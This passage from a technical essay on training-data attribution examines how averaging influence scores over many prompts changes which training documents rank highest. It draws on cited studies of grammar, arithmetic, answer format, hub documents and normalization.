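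The rate at which averaging removes the peculiar part depends on how similar the query gradients are to begin with. Suppose every query gradient has length one, and the mean cosine between the gradients of two different prompts is $c$. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, model such gradients with two parts, in order to correct comparisons between datasets for the noise in individual examples:

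$$g_k=\sqrt{c}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-c}\,\eta_k$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction of length one that all the prompts share, so it combines $u$, $v$ and $b$. The remainders $\eta_k$ are independent of one another and average to zero, with an expected squared length of 1. The mean of $m$ such gradients is

$$\bar g=\sqrt{c}\,\mu+\frac{\sqrt{1-c}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\eta_k$$

The first term has squared length $c$. Independent remainders are at right angles to one another on average, so their sum has an expected squared length of $m$, and the second term has one of $(1-c)/m$. The shared part's fraction of the averaged gradient's expected squared length is then

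$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/m}=\frac{mc}{1+(m-1)c}$$

Psychologists call this expression the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. The fraction passes one half at roughly $1/c$ prompts.

| Mean cosine between prompts | 1 prompt | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 83% | 96% |

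With a mean cosine of 0.05, the gradients of two prompts look almost unrelated, and 95% of a single gradient's squared length is specific to its prompt. In the average of 100 such gradients, 84% of the squared length is shared across prompts. A common component too weak to notice in any one prompt's ranking can therefore determine the averaged ranking.

We can't tell from the formula what the common element consists of. Suppose that, of the 0.05, general English and the answer format account for 0.03 and the behavior for 0.02, and that these parts are at right angles to each other. Going from one prompt to 100 then raises the behavior's share of the squared length from 2% to 34%, but it also raises the share from general English and the answer format from 3% to 50%. The ratio between them stays at three to two for any number of prompts, so even with unlimited prompts, the behavior would account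 for only 40% of the averaged gradient's squared length.

It is also optimistic to assume that the remainders are independent, because replies to the same prompt share its topic. Averaging them reduces the effect of phrasing but not of the topic, so they help less than the same number of replies to different prompts. Suppose two replies to one prompt have a mean cosine of 0.25, against 0.05 for replies to different prompts. If we average ten replies to one prompt, 15% of the average's squared length is common to all the prompts. If we average one reply to each of ten prompts, the share is 34%.

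The averaged gradient also gets shorter as the remainders cancel. At $c=0.05$ and 100 prompts, it is about a quarter as long as a single gradient. The shorter length doesn't affect the ranking, but raw scores from single-prompt and prompt-averaged rankings aren't comparable, so a lower top score after averaging doesn't mean that the method found less influential documents.

### Why extreme matches are slow to disappear

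The shared fraction describes only the query gradient, but a document's score also depends on the document's own gradient. Even if only 16% of the averaged gradient's squared length is peculiar to individual prompts, a document with an exceptionally strong match to one prompt can still rank near the top. It falls below a thematic document only when the number of prompts exceeds the ratio of their scores. In the example above, L scored five times as high as T. If it had scored 200 times as high, it would take more than 200 prompts to rank L below T.

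Such ratios occur because influence scores have heavy tails. To reach a given average through one match alone, a document must score $m$ times that average on the matching prompt. How much the heavy tails slow dilution depends roughly on how many documents score that high.

Suppose the number of documents scoring above $x$ falls off as $1/x^2$, a power law, and 5,000 documents in a corpus of five million exceed some threshold on one prompt. If scores are averaged over ten prompts, a document that matches only one of them must score more than ten times the threshold on that prompt for its average to exceed the threshold. About 50 documents per prompt do so, or about 500 across all ten. Averaging therefore reduces the number of these lone matches above the threshold by only a factor of ten. If the number of documents fell off exponentially, as in a thin-tailed distribution, essentially none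 would score ten times the threshold.

More generally, if the count falls off as $1/x^{\alpha}$, the number of lone matches above a fixed average changes in proportion to $m^{1-\alpha}$. Going from one prompt to 100 removes 90% of them if $\alpha$ is 1.5, but none if $\alpha$ is 1, because the extra opportunities for a match exactly offset the division by $m$. This assumes that the power law continues well beyond any observed score. Still, the rough power law that Grosse and colleagues found is reason to expect some surface matches in a list from ten or twenty prompts.

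### The mean, the maximum and normalized averages

Some methods keep each document's highest score over the prompts. In the example, the maximum is 10 for L, 3 for G and 2 for T, and L stays first however many prompts there are. Adding prompts can make the ranking worse, because every new prompt brings its own surface matches and taking the maximum never lowers their scores.

Taking the maximum over prompts can still work better than averaging for choosing training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by how close they are to examples from ten standard tests of language models. It measures closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and does not compute influence scores. Models averaged 62.2% on the tests when trained on documents selected by closeness to their nearest test example,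 58.2% when documents were selected by average closeness to the examples, and 56.0% without this selection.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports a similar result. In pilot experiments, the best way to combine queries within a task was to take the top document for each query in turn until the selection was large enough. Across tasks, averaging the scores also did worse than taking turns.

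These results concern selecting training data, which has a different goal from explaining a behavior. Someone selecting data for ten tests wants material for each one, so a document that helps with only one kind of question is useful. Explaining a behavior means looking for what the prompts have in common. If each of ten behavior prompts has its own version of document L, taking turns among the prompts fills the first ten places with surface matches.

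The mean can understate a document's influence when the behavior has several distinct components. If a fifth of the prompts concern deception and a document affects only those, its average over all prompts is a fifth of its average on the deception prompts. A reasonable compromise is to take the mean within each group of related prompts and then the maximum across groups, as LESS does with subtasks. The researcher has to know the groups in advance, and each group needs enough prompts to dilute the surface matches.

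A plain mean gives more weight to prompts with long gradients, which can also bring a surface match back to the top. If prompt 1's gradient in the example were ten times as long, the averages over ten prompts would be 10 for L, 5.7 for G and 3.8 for T. Dividing each query gradient by its length, which Bergson offers as an option, restores the earlier averages of 1, 3 and 2.

Differences between tasks cause the same problem. *ICONS* (2025), a method for selecting training data for image-and-text models, found that averaging raw influence scores favors tasks whose scores vary more or have an unusual mean. On one test the mean influence score was 0.00168, and on two others it was slightly negative. As one remedy, the paper tries subtracting each task's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before averaging.

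Normalizing the documents' gradients is a separate decision. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it discards information when the documents of interest have long gradients, as mislabeled examples do in their data. They suggest dividing only by the length of the query's gradient. Neither this nor *ICONS*'s rescaling does much to reduce the effect of an extreme match. Both multiply all of a query's scores by the same constant or add the same constant to them, so on prompt 1 the gap between L and T stays just as large relative to the other gaps.

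Ranks limit the effect of extreme matches, because first place counts the same however large the lead. In a corpus of a million documents, L's score of 0 on the second prompt might put it around place 500,000, so its average rank over the two prompts would be far worse than that of a document near the top for both. G would do even better than T, since ranks don't reflect why a document scores high. Average ranks also lose the link to the counterfactual, because they do not estimate how much any measurement would change if a document had more weight.

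Vitel and Chhabra tested two alternatives to the mean. One adds up ranks. The other gives $k$ votes to the worst-scoring training example for each validation example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. They added wrong labels to standard language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned models on the noisy data, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, voting usually gave better accuracy than the mean when the scores came from TracIn or from DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian. Voting gave worse accuracy than the mean with cosine scores.

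The gains with TracIn fit the idea that a few large scores distort a plain mean. But Vitel and Chhabra combined scores across model layers as well as validation examples, and their alternatives to the mean also ignored validation examples that the model got wrong, so we can't attribute the gains to the treatment of prompts alone. Their test also measures how well a method places bad labels at the bottom of a ranking, whereas a researcher studying a behavior needs the right documents at the top, where generic documents can outrank thematic ones.

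## When does averaging bring up documents about the theme?

Averaging favors documents about the theme over documents that merely share wording with a prompt only if the thematic documents influence most of the prompts in the same direction. The simplest test would rank the same documents by single prompts and by the average over all prompts, then check which ranking puts more documents about the behavior near the top. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Kowal and colleagues argue that a single query biases attribution towards wording, but they replace the query with a direction inside the model that represents a concept instead of averaging over queries. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering training data with half of their 44 questions worked as well as using all 44, but this compares two averages rather than an average with a single prompt.

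The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies that either ranked documents separately for each prompt and checked how much the rankings agreed, or ranked them once for a whole set of prompts.

### The same procedure with different numbers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Half of the mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million training documents on each answer, including its worked steps. They then correlated the two sets of 5 million scores for each pair of questions.

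They never ranked documents by an average over questions, but we can use the correlations between questions to estimate how much of such an average would be shared. In the smaller model, the scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. If we apply the shared-fraction formula to these scores instead of to gradients, the part common to all the questions would make up about 90% of the variance in an average over 20 slope questions, and about 56% for 20 factual questions.

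Much of the difference comes from what the questions require. Every slope question requires subtracting the coordinates and dividing, so a document that teaches the formula can help with all of them. Factual questions mostly need separate documents. A pest-control company's page that mentions maggots ranked sixth for a question about the larva of a housefly but was not in the top ten for any other question. By contrast, a page of exercises on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The closest factual equivalent was a list of trivia answers, which reached the top ten for 4 of 40 questions because it happened to answer more than one of them.

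Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient, which reduces noise, and read the re-ranked lists to see what the top documents contained. Documents with slope calculations in code or equations appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Many of these were the same documents, as the researchers found only 7 with code and 13 with equations. They included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exam question about the formula.

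The top 500 documents contained the full answer for 7.4% of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's, compared with 55% and 30% of the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned a procedure from documents that demonstrate it. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. Averaging suits this pattern because it gives a high rank to documents that have a small positive influence on every question.

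### Procedure or layout?

The slope questions also had the same wording, and many of the answers had the same layout. To check the effect of these similarities, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that look like the mathematical ones but state the answer. One says that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions, so words such as "slope" and the instruction to think step by step explain little of the 0.32 correlation.

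The control's answer is short and leaves out the worked calculation, so the control can't rule out that a document scores high on all the real slope questions because it sets out equations line by line. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that layout contributes. In the smaller model, two arithmetic answers with nearly identical layouts, both of which multiply a number by 2, had a correlation of 0.94. Two others with less similar layouts had a correlation of only 0.49, although they also work out a bracket and then multiply.

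To allow for such similarities, the researchers found the highest correlation between each group's questions and comparison questions of another kind, then counted how many pairs within the group had a higher correlation.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
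| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The slope questions pass this test well. But for linear equations, Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities, even though all 20 questions use the same algebra. The highest correlation between two factual questions, 0.63, also seems to come from format. One question is about the chemical symbol for gold and the other is about the name of the housefly's larva, and both answers are one short sentence ending in a quoted word. So part of what the 20 factual questions share is probably the style of a quiz answer.

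The sources of the documents are also uncertain evidence of a shared theme. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 for mathematical questions as in the training data. But they were also overrepresented for the control questions, which require no reasoning. The function that computes a line's equation is better evidence than the fact that a document came from a site with a lot of code.

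### Grammar with the evidence removed

In an ordinary corpus, nobody knows for certain which documents a model learned a skill from. To make this easier to establish, Sindlinger and colleagues split the training data into sentences that have a certain property and sentences that lack it. They trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property, then kept the test items that only the first model got right. The removed sentences presumably made the difference on these items, so a good ranking should put those sentences at the top.

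The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. The researchers trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens and scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

In aggregate, the method worked. For most combinations of pattern, attribution method and amount of training data, the mean score was higher for sentences with the property than for the rest. This is an average over groups of training sentences. It is not a prompt-averaged ranking, and the researchers did not produce one. Their rankings for single test items were much less consistent:

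| Property | Example of correct use | Highest share of top-ten sentences with the property | BM25 compared with the best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
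| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | 26% | Worse |

The contrast helps explain both the best and worst keyword results. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for "himself". Any sentence containing that word has a reflexive pronoun. For facts, the subtraction leaves only the name of the correct answer, so a sentence that mentions France scores about the same whether or not it also mentions Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

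Sentences that contain a pattern can have a clearly higher mean score and still be rare in the top ten, because only the most extreme scores reach the top ten. Suppose that 1% of 5 million sentences contain a pattern, that the scores for one query follow a bell curve, and that the pattern raises a sentence's score by half a standard deviation. Over 50,000 sentences this difference would be unmistakable, but only about one of the top ten sentences would contain the pattern. Sentences without it are 99 times as numerous, so more of them get extreme scores by chance.

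Averaging the scores over 25 queries reduces the standard deviation to a fifth if the pattern raises the score on every query and all other variation is independent between queries. The same rise then equals 2.5 standard deviations instead of 0.5, and nearly all of the top ten documents would contain the pattern. In practice, heavy tails and generic documents would reduce this gain.

These results are hard to apply to a plain average because the contrast already removes most surface matches and generic influence. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results stayed fairly close to the contrastive ones for "there" sentences, "which" questions and facts, but the correct sentence was not enough for reflexives or for words that need a negation.

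Facts were also difficult because removing the sentences about a fact often did not stop the model from learning it. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. In the top-ten lists for the Wikipedia model, 19% of sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer, while 66% mentioned only one of the two. Some were fragments, such as a city name and a date. These score high because the method divides by gradient length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. If prompts about many facts were averaged, there would be no single set of supporting sentences to find.

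For grammar, many of the apparent misses were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun still agrees with the subject. Counting only sentences with the exact pattern therefore underestimates how much of a list is about the theme.

### A ranking that averages over hundreds of sentence pairs

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied such related sentences directly, and they did rank documents by an average. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and examined 15 grammatical phenomena, with 307 to 462 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each. For a pair with correct sentence $x^+$ and incorrect sentence $x^-$, the margin $m$ is the log-probability of $x^+$ minus that of $x^-$. The measurement for a phenomenon is

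$$f=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{(x^+,x^-)\in Q_p}-\log\sigma\big(m(x^+,x^-)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of sentence types that test the phenomenon, $Q_p$ holds the pairs of type $p$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula averages within each type first, so a type with many pairs does not dominate. It also gives each pair's gradient a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. A pair on which the model has no preference gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a margin of 3 gets about 0.05. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the pairs that the model finds difficult.

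The researchers used hand-written rules to set aside sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. They then retrained each model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. Accuracy on new pairs fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. This happened for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

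Two further results suggest that the averaged ranking reflected the theme. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on the others by only 0.3, so their effect was mostly specific to that phenomenon. Related phenomena also shared more of these sentences, with an average overlap of 11.7% within a grammatical category and 5.8% between categories.

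Shared vocabulary explains little of this. Dai and colleagues gave BM25 all the words in a phenomenon's pairs, so the keyword ranking also covered the whole set. The influential sentences had a mean BM25 score only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences, and about half that of the sentences BM25 chose. Removing BM25's choices also did less damage than removing the influential sentences. Structure mattered more than vocabulary. In the 11 phenomena that allowed a comparison, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the researchers' rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

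One phenomenon concerns which noun a reflexive pronoun refers to, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". In both sentences, "themselves" agrees with the main noun of the subject ("adults" or "personalities") rather than a nearby name ("Victoria" or "ESPN"), although the training sentence has no clause like "who left Victoria".

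This is the best evidence that an averaged ranking can find a theme beyond exact matches. It does not show that averaging was responsible, because Dai and colleagues did not rank sentences by any single pair, and every pair already contained a contrast. The new test pairs also came from the same sentence templates as the pairs behind the ranking. Some of the largest drops were in phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one where they started at 31% accuracy. The researchers note that, for these phenomena, the removal may have changed preferences tied to the templates rather than the grammar.

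The two grammar studies overlap enough for a rough comparison. For quantifiers after "there", 90% of the top 100 sentences in the averaged ranking contained the construction, compared with at most 86% of the top ten for single items in Sindlinger and colleagues' work. For words such as "anymore" and "ever" with a negation, the figures were 68% for the averaged ranking and at most 51% for single items. The averaged lists look slightly better, particularly as they are ten times as long, but the studies used different corpora, models and filters, any of which could explain the gap.

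### A theme spread over many articles

Carefully matched pairs are easier to write for grammar than for topics or values. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined passages about animal welfare that a group of volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles on supermarkets, restaurant chains, politicians and other subjects. They wrote 80 questions about the subjects' animal welfare records and 90 general questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

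They combined the questions in two ways. With TrackStar and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they ranked 72 passages separately for each question and then averaged the share of the top ten that the volunteers had written. The volunteers wrote half of the 72, and the other half were passages on other matters from the same articles. The average share was 66.6% for the animal welfare questions and 49.4% for the general ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

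They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and used MAGIC to produce a single ranking for each set of questions. For the animal welfare questions, all of the top ten were the volunteers' passages in each of five runs with different training orders. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were the volunteers' passages.

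Averaging may have contributed to the rise from two thirds to all ten, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell. MAGIC is a far more accurate method, the second model had just trained on the passages, and writing about animal welfare is easier to distinguish from random Wikipedia text than from another section of the same article. Brazilek and colleagues did not compare the two ways of combining questions using the same documents and method.

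The results for the general questions show that company names alone were not enough to raise the volunteers' passages in the ranking. Shared vocabulary could still explain the rise, since a question about a supermarket's animal welfare policy uses words that such passages are likely to contain.

The averaged ranking was also less stable for individual documents than for the group. A section about a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others were in three. The recurring passages described specific, dated commitments or policies, while short statements of politicians' positions tended to rank low. A list like this is better evidence that passages about animal welfare matter as a group than that any one passage does.

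Brazilek and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on the volunteers' passages and another on the random ones. The first predicted text about animal welfare better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the second. The abstract describes this text as held out from training, but the methods section describes a test on the same two sets of passages used for fine-tuning. Although the title refers to values, the experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't show how the passages affect what a chatbot tells its users.

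### A common cause and varied prompts

Averaging brings up documents about the theme only if the same documents influence the model's responses to many of the prompts. Pages that explain slopes meet this condition, unlike pages about single facts. It is not obvious in advance whether the documents behind a trait such as giving harmful advice would meet it. A model could have learned to give dangerous medical advice from one group of documents and reckless financial advice from another, with little overlap between them. Averaging over medical and financial questions would then understate the influence of each group.

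Researchers can check this by correlating the scores for individual prompts before averaging them. Ruis and colleagues did so, but only for about 80 questions at a time, because they had to keep every query gradient in memory.

The prompts must also differ in everything except the behavior. The prompts about slopes do not, so their correlations cannot separate the effect of procedure from that of layout. A better set might ask for the steepness of a hiking trail, the rate at which a price rises and the output of a short program, with answers in prose, tables and code. If the pages about slopes still scored high on all of these prompts, layout would probably not be the reason. Questions about animal welfare could describe cages or long transport times without using the phrase "animal welfare".

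Varying the prompts removes their shared wording and layout, which lowers the correlation between their scores. A varied set therefore has to be larger, but the documents it ranks highest are more likely to be there because of the behavior.

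## When does averaging bring up documents that influence almost every prompt?

Averaging removes what is specific to each prompt and keeps what the prompts share, so it can favor documents that would score high on almost any prompt. This can happen when the prompts share an answer format, when a few documents have large effects on most of what the model does, or when so much of the training data supports the behavior that no small set of documents stands out. These causes can produce similar lists but need different corrections.

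### A shared answer format

Researchers sometimes have good reason to ask for the same answer format in every prompt. Betley and colleagues, for example, got misaligned answers more often when they asked for JSON. If every answer in a prompt set is in JSON, all the query gradients share a component for brackets, quotation marks and field names, and averaging preserves it.

To separate the effect of format from the effect of the task, Kim and colleagues took questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of Python code. They put each set of questions into seven answer formats: true/false, yes/no, JSON, and multiple choice with options labeled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. This produced 35 datasets, two of which could share a task but not a format, or the reverse. The researchers grouped the formats into three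 classes: two-way judgments, multiple choice and JSON.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, so that answers with the same words would not look similar for that reason alone. They then took the mean cosine $\hat c(A,B)$ between examples from datasets $A$ and $B$ and corrected it for the noise in individual examples:

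$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $c_A$ is the mean cosine between two different examples from $A$. If this mean is 0.05 in both datasets, and examples from different datasets have a mean cosine of 0.02, the corrected value is 0.4.

Pairs of datasets with the same class of format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. When the task was the same but the class of format differed, the cosine was close to 0, no higher than for pairs that shared neither. Format mattered more than task in all eight models, which came from four families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also mattered more at every training stage the researchers checked.

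The cosine between two averaged gradients approaches the corrected value as the averages cover more examples. With the numbers above, one query and one document that share only a class of format have an expected cosine of 0.02, which is easily lost among other similarities. If the query gradient is an average over 100 prompts in that format, the expected cosine with the same document rises to about 0.08, because the inner product stays the same while the gradient becomes only a quarter as long. The contribution of a component for the behavior grows by the same factor, but averaging also removes many of the surface matches that would otherwise rank above the format matches.

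The task also seems to affect these gradients. A dataset's corrected cosine with itself is 1 by definition, and changing the task within a class of format lowered it to about 0.4. But the task's effect in one format doesn't resemble its effect in another, so a ranking might pick out the right task among documents in the prompts' format and still miss documents that teach the same thing in another format.

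Most of the answers in the experiment are a letter, a word or a short piece of JSON, so their gradients can reflect little besides format. A reply with three paragraphs of bad advice contains much more. Kim and colleagues also note that all five benchmarks are in English, that JSON was the only format in its class, and that they chose the classes themselves. They studied only fine-tuning examples and treat the influence of pretraining documents as a separate question. Others have found more abstract matches among those documents. Kim and colleagues did not correct their cosines for curvature, but doing so may not solve the problem, since Chang and colleagues applied such a correction and still found documents that matched their sentence templates.

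Longer text shows some signs of the same effect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the examples selected for their gradient similarity to harmful data were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. They also cite *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which looks for the training data behind the confidence that models express in their answers. They interpret the retrieved examples as matching surface markers of certainty rather than content. Phrases such as "I am certain" occur in answers on any subject, so averaging over many subjects would not remove such matches. According to the confidence study, the most influential examples can mislead on their own, and statistics over all the top examples are more informative.

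### The format of examples that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues then looked at training examples that LESS had selected for three target tests. For each test, LESS had selected 5% of a pool of 270,679 examples, which contained no data from the tests. LESS averages the gradients of its target examples, so a format they share could affect which training examples it selects. The last column below multiplies each format's share of the pool by its over-representation.

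| Target test | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | A letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH, hard reasoning problems | Chain of thought (written-out reasoning) | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | A short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

For every test, LESS selected a disproportionate number of examples in the test's own format. But letter answers, the format MMLU uses, are so rare in the pool that they make up only about 3% of the MMLU selection. The share of long free-form answers changed more, from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection, so LESS shifted the selection towards brief answers in general, not just letters.

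These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment with 35 datasets, because format and content are correlated in the pool. Examples with written-out reasoning also tend to pose problems that need reasoning, so LESS could have selected them for either quality. The labels are uncertain too. They were assigned by rules and matched a person's labels on 27 of 30 examples, but the rules classified much written-out reasoning as ordinary long text. Counting every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source as chain of thought lowers the figure for BBH from 2.4 to 1.7.

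A document's high rank can also be correct when it comes from a format match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the right format often does raise test scores, and they dispute only the view that gradient similarity identifies related tasks. A document full of JSON may well make a JSON answer more likely. If influence is measured by the loss on the whole answer, that document should rank high, even if it contributed nothing to the harmful content.

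### Documents with large effects on everything

A document can also rank high because it changes the model a lot. Its influence on a query is the length of the parameter displacement it causes, multiplied by the length of the query gradient and by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A document whose displacement is 20 times the usual length needs a cosine of only 0.05 to match the score of an ordinary document with a cosine of 1.

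Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens in a small network trained to sort photographs into ten categories. They listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images, so each listed image appeared about ten times on average. Many were unusual or mislabeled. The model gave their labels a mean probability of only 0.511, and examples with a high loss tend to have long gradients.

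Such examples have real effects. For 100 test images of handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the most influential training example and retrained a simple classifier. Removing it changed the model's parameters and its errors across the training set about ten times as much as removing an example chosen by their own method, which penalizes effects on the whole model. Such an example affects the prediction being explained, but it also affects many others, so it explains little about any one of them.

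Such a document stays near the top of an average if it helps nearly every prompt, as document G does in the earlier example, because its average does not shrink as prompts are added. If it is as likely to hurt a prompt as to help it, its scores partly cancel, but its average shrinks more slowly than that of a surface match. An outlier that typically scores 20 in either direction would still average about 2 or −2 over 100 prompts, which is as large an effect as that of a thematic document that contributes 2 to every prompt.

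*Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. Its models analyze a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, and they judge a possible link by comparing it with links in the training data. For each of 25,148 query links, the researchers found the ten nearest of 204,585 training links. If all training links were equally likely to appear, each would be on one or two of these lists. When the researchers measured similarity with dot products, one link from a sentence beginning "Please find" was on 19,407 lists, or 77% of them. It was a near neighbor of links as different as those in "Jennifer M. Anderson" and "after all".

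Hubs are items that are near neighbors of a large share of all queries. In the model with the "Please find" hub, the nearest training link had the same grammatical relation as the query only 16% of the time. These neighbors were found by similarity between learned representations, not by influence scores, so the counts do not carry over to training-data attribution. But an unnormalized influence score is also a dot product, and one very long vector can have the same effect on the rankings.

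Normalization greatly reduces this repetition. The image lists contained 26,430 different images when Barshan and colleagues divided each score by the length of the displacement, and no link was on more than 82 lists when Ouchi and colleagues used cosines. But normalization can't remove a document whose gradient points in a direction that all the prompts share, because dividing by length doesn't change the direction.

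In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that the highest-ranked training examples can explain a particular answer poorly. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ranked 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 test examples. They then tried to reconstruct each test example's gradient as a weighted average of the gradients of a few selected training examples.

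With ten random examples, the squared error was about 1.8 times the squared length of the test gradient. With the ten examples that LESS or DataInf ranked as most influential in either direction, it was 170 to 190 times the squared length. With the ten best keyword matches from BM25, it was less than 1% of the squared length.

The weights had to add up to one, so they could not shrink a set of gradients that were all too long. Very long gradients among the top-ranked examples would therefore produce errors of this size. Gradient length may also explain why the ten least influential examples did slightly better than random ones. If their gradients are close to zero, any average of them is too, and the squared error is about equal to the squared length of the test gradient. This is roughly what the researchers found.

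In a second test, which did not rely on this reconstruction, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one more step on the selected examples. On average, selections with large reconstruction errors were no better than random ones at making the original answer more likely. They cite earlier findings about examples that influence everything, but they did not count how often the same examples appeared for different test examples, and they do not establish what caused the poor results.

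### A behavior that most of the data supports

Some behaviors don't come from a small set of documents. Almost any English text helps a model write grammatical English, and many web pages help it give advice. If the prompts measure such a behavior, the top documents may rank highly for incidental reasons.

Suppose the scores of a million documents vary by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If 100 of these documents support the behavior and each gains 6 points for it, nearly all of the top 100 will be supporting documents. If all million documents gain 6 points, the order doesn't change, and chance alone decides the top 100. Averaging over more prompts reduces the chance variation but doesn't help rank the supporting documents against each other.

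Supporting documents can also have low scores because there are many of them. Once a model has learned something well from many texts, it predicts each of them easily, and their gradients are small. Removing one makes little difference because the others contain the same information. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that related examples generally influence a prediction as a group, and that the group's effect can be much larger than the sum of the individual effects. Scores for single documents can therefore understate the importance of a large group of documents.

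Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment on facts indirectly supports this. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, as well as those that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. The model trained without these sentences still knew about 400 of the roughly 660 facts that the full Wikipedia model knew. For the other corpus, the figure was about 60 of 113.

More than half of the known facts thus did not depend on the sentences most likely to state them. The models may have combined separate mentions of common names, or defaulted to answers that are frequent in general. The filter may also have missed alternative names. Finding a necessary set of sentences can be hard even for a single fact, but this result does not show what a prompt-averaged ranking for a broad behavior would return.

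Fine-tuning datasets can have the same property. In the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, every document supports the behavior to some degree. Ranking the documents can still be useful if the degrees differ. In datasets that were half harmful and half benign, Kowal and colleagues observed that some harmful examples were more misaligned than others and produced models with higher scores for the trait. The influence scores therefore matter as well as the order. If the document in 1,000th place scores almost as high as the first, the top ten are barely more influential than the rest of the first thousand, even if they all look relevant.

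### Two checks on a ranking

A researcher can test for these problems without retraining the model. One check is to count how many single-prompt lists contain a document. Ouchi and colleagues used such a count to find hubs, and it works equally well for influence scores. For $m$ prompts and lists of length $k$,

$$N_k(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}_j(z)\le k\big]$$

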